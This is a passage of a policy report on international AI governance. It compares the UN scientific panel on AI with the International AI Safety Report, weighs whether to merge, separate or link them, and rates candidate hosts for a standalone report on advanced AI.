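The proposal by Pouget and colleagues was partly prediction, but they were trying to change the UN's plan when they recommended a slower cycle with deep government involvement. Drafts of the Global Digital Compact already described a UN panel that would report every year. The UN did not take their advice, and Resolution 79/325 provides for an annual report that scientists write and governments cannot amend.

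Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely technical, scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on AI risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. They were partly right about dilution. The UN panel covered biological misuse in far less depth than the Safety Report did, but it still gave AI risks prominence, making inadequate safeguards its chief warning and loss of control the subject of its first thematic brief. The thin coverage may be due more to the four-month deadline than to the panel's design, so the full report in 2027 will be a fairer test.

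The prediction about legitimacy is harder to judge. The Safety Report's advisory panel has nominees from far fewer governments than voted for the UN panel's members or sent delegations to Geneva, where the UN panel presented its report. However, the governments in Geneva neither adopted nor rejected the findings. The UN panel has reached a large audience without letting governments edit the text, but it has not gained their commitment. Joint drafting might have produced more commitment, though the climate panel's experience with its 1.5°C report suggests this is far from certain.

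Speed was one of the main reasons for a second report. Pouget and colleagues feared that a UN report would take too long for a subject that changes so quickly. The panel's four-month turnaround does not prove them wrong, because they had a government-drafted report in mind. However, both bodies now publish full reports roughly once a year and can issue shorter ones in between, so a minister no longer needs a second institution just to get recent evidence.

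Pouget and colleagues suggested that a broad report might run into political difficulty if, for example, Britain and the United States worried that it was diluting the discussion of risk. Instead, the American government objected to the UN being involved at all, and the open disputes were over the panel's existence and membership, not the wording of its findings.

A separate report has not avoided these problems. The United States had a nominee for the interim report and the first full report, but not for the 2026 edition. Pouget and colleagues wanted the British-led report's successor to include more countries and have a permanent home, but neither has happened. Their advice to keep the British-led process going in the meantime has worked better. Without that process, governments would have had no international scientific report on AI between January 2025 and July 2026.

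The two existing reports are therefore more alike than the two in the proposal. Scientists write both, and nobody has created the slow report that governments would help to draft. Given the problems line-by-line approval has caused the climate panel, this is probably no great loss. But supporters of having two reports can no longer argue that governments would play a different role in each.

### Merging the reports

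The best argument for merging the reports is that governments would all work from one scientific account. With two, a government can quote whichever report suits it, and a small ministry has to read both and work out why they differ. Leading scientists would also have only one set of drafts to write and review.

A merged report would also treat governments more equally. The United Nations says its panel gives its assessments to all member states at the same time, whereas the Safety Report's nominees comment on a draft and see a near-final version. More than 160 UN members have no nominee, so they learn the results later. The delay is a matter of weeks or months, but it reinforces the impression that the Safety Report belongs to a select group of countries.

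The UN panel can also claim to be more permanent than the Safety Report, which began at a summit and has no settled future. According to a United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa, one of the panel's co-chairs, told governments in June 2026 that they had created a standing body: "It's not a summit. It's not a communiqué." But the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel continues, so the difference is smaller than Ressa suggested.

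That review is also the main danger in a merger. If governments closed or weakened the only body, no international assessment of advanced AI would be left. Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, warns that scientific bodies lose authority and decline when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Nobody can yet tell whether the UN panel will strike that balance. After a merger, governments would also lose the Safety Report's longer treatment of severe risks, unless the UN gave the panel much more money and staff.

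The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not asked for a merger. It claims a "distinct position" among assessments and calls the work of other expert groups valuable but limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity. It does not name the Safety Report, though all three limits apply to that report to some extent. The panel also says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so governments could ask it for a yearly brief on advanced AI without creating a new institution.

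The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which had co-hosted the 2024 workshop, probably came closest to proposing that the work be merged. In 2025 it suggested a UN working group on advanced systems, under a committee without direct ties to government. This was very different from the 2024 idea of scientists and governments writing the UN report together. The Initiative did not ask for the Safety Report to close, but the more successful such a working group was, the harder it would be to justify paying for a separate report.

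### Keeping two independent reports

Two independent bodies are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The UN panel depends on the General Assembly and a few donors, while the Safety Report depends mainly on the UK government, so neither a General Assembly vote nor a British budget cut could end both. Because a missed warning about AI could do serious harm, funding a second report as a safeguard seems reasonable.

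Independence also lets each body correct the other. If the UN panel describes a risk too confidently, as it arguably did with biological misuse, readers can compare its wording with the Safety Report's longer account. This would be harder if one team had written everything.

The main drawback of having two reports is duplication. Both cover AI agents, cyberattacks, jobs and the difficulty of testing advanced systems, and both teams have to keep that coverage up to date. Britain raised this problem at the June 2026 briefing. Two reports can also leave gaps if each team assumes that the other will cover a subject. For example, the Safety Report dropped its separate section on bias, but nobody had promised that the UN panel would cover bias in equal depth.

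Yoshua Bengio is the most prominent supporter of continuing both reports. On 20 February 2026, eight days after the General Assembly appointed him to the UN panel, he spoke at a session on the new Safety Report. He stressed the importance of independent scientific assessments and promised to keep supporting them, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). This suggests he did not expect the UN panel to make the Safety Report unnecessary, though as the report's chair he is likely to see its value.

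### How the two could be linked

Pouget and colleagues favour a third arrangement, in which the reports stay separate but have a defined relationship. If it worked well, the UN panel would gain the Safety Report's technical depth, and the Safety Report would reach governments that have no part in it.

The main danger is linking the two reports too closely. If the Safety Report had to wait for a UN meeting, a political delay at the UN would also delay the scientists' findings. Officials might also press the two teams to make their conclusions match. Pouget and colleagues warn that some governments could reject a UN report that relied on a single outside source, because they would feel excluded.

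An outside report does not need a formal link to influence the UN. In 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change it had commissioned from the economist Nicholas Stern. Pouget and colleagues say that the UN incorporated the review into its broader work and that this made both the review and the UN's own reports more credible and influential. The Safety Report is similar in that Britain commissioned it too, and other governments could judge both reports on their merits.

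The Stern Review therefore supports separate reports, but it also weakens the case for formal coordination. The Safety Report has already had a similar effect, as the UN panel cites it without any apparent agreement to do so. A formal link could make such influence more predictable. Without one, a good outside report may influence the UN, but the UN panel can still overlook the part that a government most needs.

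The table lists four ways to make a link. The first three come directly from Pouget and colleagues, who treat the fourth as something a memorandum would contain.

| Tool | What it would add | What exists now | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | A public agreement on what each body covers and how the UN would use the Safety Report | Apparently nothing | Somebody has to sign for the Safety Report |
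| Observer status or mutual membership | Each body could follow the other's work before publication | The UN nominates an adviser to the Safety Report | Observers may press for matching conclusions |
| Shared experts, advisers or staff | Quick, informal exchange of evidence | Bengio and at least two others work on both | The same people may judge the same evidence twice |
| Formal request for input | Evidence on a named subject by an agreed date | The UN panel cites the Safety Report when it chooses | The UN panel could come to depend on one supplier |

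The Safety Report is a project, not an organisation with its own members, and its secretariat sits mainly in a British government institute. The UN would therefore probably have to sign a memorandum with Britain, and governments that already see the report as British would then like it even less. A memorandum would make more sense once the report has a permanent host.

Observer status would be easier. The UN's nominee can already comment on the Safety Report's drafts, and resolution 79/325 allows the UN panel to consult outside experts informally. The panel could probably invite a Safety Report writer to a working group without changing its rules. Pouget and colleagues also suggest regular meetings and joint events, and the AI summits would be a convenient place to hold them.

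A formal request for input looks the most useful of the four. The UN panel could, for example, ask the Safety Report team to review the evidence on biological misuse, with references and a statement of what remains uncertain. The panel would then decide what to say and explain any disagreement with the review. This would have taken little effort in 2026, and the panel's readers would probably have had sources they could check.

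The same method could bring in other organisations, reducing dependence on one supplier. An article in The Global Observatory about how the UN panel should assess risk names the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and UNESCO's observatory on AI ethics as bodies that could collect data for the panel. They would not have to join the panel, and would monitor as many countries as possible using a fixed set of measures so that the panel could compare one year with the next.

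The timing would also help. If a third Safety Report appears in February 2027, the UN panel will have about three months to use it before the Global Dialogue in May. But neither report should wait for the other. If the Safety Report is late, the UN panel can use the previous edition and say so.

### The same people and sources in both reports

Bengio, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN panel's secretariat, have had roles in both reports. So have people from Mila, the institute Bengio founded.

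Bengio has a third role, as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, according to the UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report*. The board published a brief on AI deception in March 2026, which the UN panel cites.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also cites the Safety Report team's work eight times, seven times for the 2026 edition and once for the first Key Update. These citations are few for a report with 386 references, but they support some of its most important statements. The panel cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, for the claim that confidence in safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the judgement that current ways of governing AI are insufficient. It also cites the report on why downloadable models are hard to control.

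On these points, one group of scientists was citing the other, so the agreement between the two reports deserves less confidence than if each group had reached them separately. A minister who reads both reports might assume that they had.

Suppose two scientists each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and neither answer is more likely beforehand. If they work independently, both will be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 94%. If the second scientist copies the first, they always agree, and the chance stays at 80%.

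The two AI reports fall between these cases. The UN panel has 40 members, most of whom had no obvious role in the Safety Report, and its findings needed broad agreement among them. Their agreement on a claim adds real evidence if they checked the claim against the original studies, but very little if they trusted the Safety Report. The preliminary report does not state which they did.

Overlap has advantages. People who work on both reports can spot contradictions early, use the same definitions and save the second team from repeating a long search for evidence. A minister who received two incompatible accounts of the same risk might well ignore both. It would also be odd for the UN panel to avoid citing the most detailed international review of advanced AI just because Bengio chaired it.

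However, sharing a chair has not made the reports consistent, as their different wording on biological misuse shows. Governments are therefore getting some of the disadvantages of overlap without the full benefit. The different wording is some evidence that Bengio does not dictate what the UN panel writes, since he could easily have supplied the Safety Report's wording if he had wanted the reports to be identical.

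Two changes would make agreement between the reports more informative. First, when the UN panel adopts a judgement from the Safety Report, it could also cite the original studies and state whether its own members had checked them. Second, the two bodies could eventually have different chairs. It would be easier to replace the Safety Report's chair, because Britain's last announced appointment covered only 2025, whereas the UN panel's members serve until early 2029. The report would lose some of its standing without Bengio, and a new chair would need time to win the trust of scientists who disagree with each other. But one person's illness, resignation or loss of reputation could no longer damage both reports at once.

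## Who could host a separate report on advanced AI?

Britain has promised to run the Safety Report only until the participating countries agree on a permanent home for it. None of the candidates looks ready to take over now. The International Science Council would probably suit the report best in the long run, but only if governments and foundations first provided several years of funding. Until then, it makes sense to leave the report with Britain.

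### The 2024 criteria and ratings

Pouget and colleagues wanted a host that met four criteria:

- Competence: money, contacts, expertise and experience.
- Independence: the ability to learn from many governments and companies without any of them capturing the work.
- Robustness: the ability to carry on undistorted when the host, its members or its funders get into a political or commercial dispute.
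- Global inclusiveness: participation by a broad range of countries, including at the very least those most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI.

Independence and robustness are easy to confuse. A host lacks independence if a company can persuade its staff to soften a finding about that company's model. If a trade dispute between two member governments could lead one of them to stop funding the host, it lacks robustness, even if nobody tried to change the report.

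| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues called these ratings initial indications to guide a more detailed analysis. The ratings are relative, so "strong" means strong compared with the other candidates. Pouget and colleagues rated the institutes' competence as uncertain because the institutes were new, and the Council's as uncertain because it would need outside money for a project of this size.

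### The institutes' network

Pouget and colleagues rated the network before it existed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It still had the same ten members in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither China nor India is a member.

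The network's purpose has changed more than its membership. When it launched, its member institutes said they wanted to advance AI safety and help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, which is close to what an assessment does. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new focus as the science of testing AI.

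Evaluators can test a model without judging the risk it poses. For example, they can measure how well it answers questions about viruses without taking a view on whether a terrorist could use the answers. A report on risk needs "risk models", which are theories of how a measured ability could lead to real harm. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed whether evaluators should use risk models as an unresolved question.

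In July 2026, however, the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. This would help assessment writers, who often have to compare tests that different teams ran in different ways. The network therefore seems better suited to supplying evidence than to hosting the report.

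A host also needs a permanent office. Pouget and colleagues thought a secretariat could collect money from the institutes and run the report as Britain does now. Britain became the network's coordinator in December 2025, but AISI describes this as its role "in 2026", so another member may take over. The UK government did not mention a secretariat when it announced the change. The network may have one, but a rotating coordinator alone would not give the report a permanent office.

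The biggest problem is how the American institute has changed. Originally the US AI Safety Institute, it has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the institute is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

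Such aims are legitimate for a national agency, but they fit badly with hosting an independent report, because other governments might use the report's findings to justify the regulation that CAISI is meant to resist.

CAISSI is also short of money and leadership. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, July 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been running CAISSI as acting director.

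In November, AP, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the government had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Kratsios is the adviser who rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. Some people think moving closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. But it would make CAISSI less independent.

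AP also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, CAISSI did, however, ask for public comments on draft guidance, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But guidance on how to run a test doesn't show the writers of an assessment how a particular model performed. Congress had been asking since August why CAISSI no longer published those results.

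The network has also had the kind of dispute that Pouget and colleagues thought unlikely in a small technical group. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

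The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The dispute was short, but it involved the two members with the most experience of testing leading models.

These events justify three changes to the network's ratings. Its competence goes from uncertain to mixed, because the members have now produced joint guidance but rely heavily on Britain. Its independence falls from mixed to weak because of CAISSI's mandate and White House ties. Its robustness falls from strong to mixed because of the dispute over model access. Its inclusiveness stays weak. The change to independence is the most debatable, since it is based on one of ten members.

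### The OECD

The OECD already does similar work in its yearly economic reports, and it has produced some reports in formal partnership with the UN. On AI, it has an influential set of principles, a policy observatory and a network of experts from government, universities, civil society and industry. Pouget and colleagues were not sure how much work those experts would do in practice.

Events since 2024 support the OECD's strong rating for competence. Its reporting framework for AI companies, still a pilot when the ratings came out, is now in full use. The framework gives the OECD working contacts with developers, though little evidence about their models. The latest Safety Report also draws on OECD research.

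The OECD would be only partly independent as a host, because its major decisions need the agreement of all 38 member governments. When they agreed to host the report, the governments could also agree that the scientists would control the text. But any of them could later dispute the budget or the mandate.

The OECD's rating for robustness should stay mixed. Pouget and colleagues already saw OECD members dividing over how to handle advanced AI, and those divisions have since widened, especially between European members and the United States. But the American objection about authoritarian influence at the UN applies much less to the OECD, whose members are mostly aligned with the West.

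The OECD is weakest on inclusiveness. In 2024 it absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which has members outside the OECD and was then chaired by India, but China belongs to neither. China is one of the OECD's five "Key Partners", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, but Pouget and colleagues doubted that it would be invited to join the work as an equal. China has since proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so it has less reason to accept a junior role.

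On a strict reading, the OECD fails the minimum requirement of including the countries that matter most in AI. It keeps its mixed rating only because the ratings are relative and its membership is still broader than that of the institutes' network. The OECD could get around the problem by keeping the Safety Report's advisory panel, which already has a Chinese nominee. Countries don't have to be OECD members to name scientists to a panel the OECD pays for.

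### The International Science Council

The International Science Council has members around the world, including many bodies with long experience of advising governments, such as the US National Academies. It already works closely with the UN and, as a non-governmental organisation, is the most independent of the three candidates. It gained some experience of assessments by reviewing the biodiversity panel, though that was a much smaller job than producing an assessment every year.

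The Council's main weakness is that funders often pay for its work project by project, so a government that disliked one edition of the report could decline to pay for the next. Pouget and colleagues suggested combining government and philanthropic money so that losing one funder would not end the project.

They also had doubts because the Council had only recently begun to do more on AI and might have less leverage with companies than a government body. A developer has more reason to answer questions from an institute that tests its models than from an association of academies. Leverage matters less than it might seem, because companies already review drafts of the Safety Report without any legal duty to do so.

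These doubts all date from August 2024. The Council could address them by providing a current budget, a list of committed funders and the names of its AI staff. Governments should ask for all three before choosing it. Without that information, there is no good reason to change its ratings.

The Council's Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research shows how hosting might work. Its 46 member states fund it and send delegates every two years to set its main directions. An elected committee of scientists manages it between meetings. Countries with smaller research programmes can join as associates without a vote.

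A similar committee on advanced AI could charge governments a regular subscription, let their delegates endorse the questions and leave the writing to scientists. Subscriptions would provide steadier funding than project grants. Countries could also take part before they had many AI specialists of their own.

Pouget and colleagues warn that governments may feel less committed to findings when scientists do most of the work, a drawback that an AI committee would share with the Antarctic committee. The Antarctic committee's findings on climate change in Antarctica have been robust, but governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002. This drawback seems acceptable for a report meant to complement the UN panel's, because governments could still discuss the findings in the Global Dialogue or a successor.

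### Leaving the report in Britain

The British arrangement already works, and AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year if AP's comparison is right. The report's advisory panel also includes far more countries than the institutes' network.

However, the British government has political aims for AISI. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham went to the UN General Assembly to argue that AISI should play a leading role in AI regulation and safety. According to Business Standard, he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". A host that campaigns for global rules gives the United States an excuse to treat the report as part of that campaign, even if the scientists fully control the text.

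The dispute over model access would have hurt AISI more than the Safety Report. The report's writers review existing research and mainly need companies to comment on drafts, not to hand over unreleased models. AISI's staff can presumably still help the writers by spotting outdated results, but they would be worse at this if they stopped seeing new models.

### The UN, or a new body

Hosting the report at the UN would give every member state a stake in it, and governments would not need to create another institution. An independent report under the UN's name also looks more realistic than it did in 2024, now that governments have let the UN panel publish one.

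The case against the UN hosting the report has also become stronger. UN hosting already carried the risk of making both reports depend on the General Assembly. In September, the American government also showed that it was willing to ask American companies to withhold models from a close ally. It could more easily ask them to stop cooperating with the UN, whose panel it opposes. Losing that cooperation would hurt a report on advanced AI more than a broad report, because it depends more on what those companies know.

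Governments could also create a new organisation. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to be public eventually (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

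The registry would be an excellent source for an assessment, but the body would be a poor host because it would benefit from evidence that its own standards were working. Bengio's support for the idea is another reason to put the chair's role in writing. Any host that keeps him as chair would need to show that the report still makes no recommendations, even though he publicly supports a particular policy.

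### How the ranking changes

The next table updates the 2024 ratings and adds Britain and the UN, which Pouget and colleagues discussed but did not rate. Britain gets a mixed rating for independence because most of the secretariat works for the government, for robustness because one government funds the report, and for inclusiveness because most countries, now including the United States, have no nominee. The UN gets a mixed rating for competence because its first report was quick but thin in places, and for independence because the same leadership also negotiates with governments.

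| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Mixed (was uncertain) | Weak (was mixed) | Mixed (was strong) | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |
| Britain | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| UN | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Strong |

Suppose a strong rating is worth two points, a mixed rating one and a weak rating zero. An uncertain rating could turn out to be any of these, so it counts as one point here, with the possible range in brackets.

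| Candidate | All criteria equal | Inclusiveness counts double | Competence counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Science Council | 6 (5–7) | 8 (7–9) | 7 (5–9) |
| OECD | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Britain | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| UN | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Institutes' network | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The Council comes first if inclusiveness counts double, even if its competence proves weak. If competence counts double, the Council ties with the OECD and Britain, but could end up two points ahead of or behind them. The choice therefore depends largely on whether the Council can do the job. The network comes last every time, and would even with its original rating for independence. With equal weights, the original ratings would have given it four points, one behind the OECD.

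Adding up points is seriously flawed because a high score on one criterion can make up for failure on another. A worldwide membership is no help if the report comes out a year late. It is better to require competence first, then compare hosts on the other criteria. Britain and the OECD meet that requirement, but the Council does not clearly meet it yet.

The scores are too close to choose between Britain and the OECD, but to take over the report, the OECD would have to hire or borrow a team and persuade 38 governments not to interfere with the text. Its strengths are much the same as Britain's, so I would keep the next edition in Britain and use the time to find out whether the Council can raise the money. If it cannot, the OECD is a better fallback than the network.

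### The least a host must supply

Any host needs funding committed for several years at a time. With one-year grants, the staff would spend much of each year fundraising, and every funder could decide whether to pay for the next edition based on the latest one. Three years seems a reasonable minimum, with the amounts published and no single funder paying for most of the work.

Hosting a report need not be expensive. At an illustrative $200,000 a year for each of the Safety Report's 14 secretariat staff, the secretariat would cost $2.8 million a year, which is less than 4% of AISI's budget but more than a quarter of CAISSI's. Paying the writers would add to the total.

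The staff matter as much as the money, because they know the reviewers, the companies and the previous drafts. A new host should borrow some of the current team from AISI and Mila for at least one edition. Otherwise it would have to learn the process while producing a report to a deadline.

The host also needs agreements with AI companies. At a minimum, each company should name somebody to answer the writers' questions and check drafts for errors. The host could use a trusted intermediary for confidential test results, and would also have to decide what the writers may publish. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a sensible starting point, described by AISI, in which evaluators are open about the purpose and method of a test but hold back details that would help somebody misuse the model.

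The host must guarantee the chair's editorial control in writing. The chair should decide the text and the publication date, and the host should be able to remove the chair only for stated reasons such as misconduct. If the largest funder objected to a finding about a company in its own country, its nominee could publish a dissent, but the funder could not delay the report. The Safety Report's 2024 rules are a good model, and a new host should formally adopt them before it hires anyone or accepts any money.
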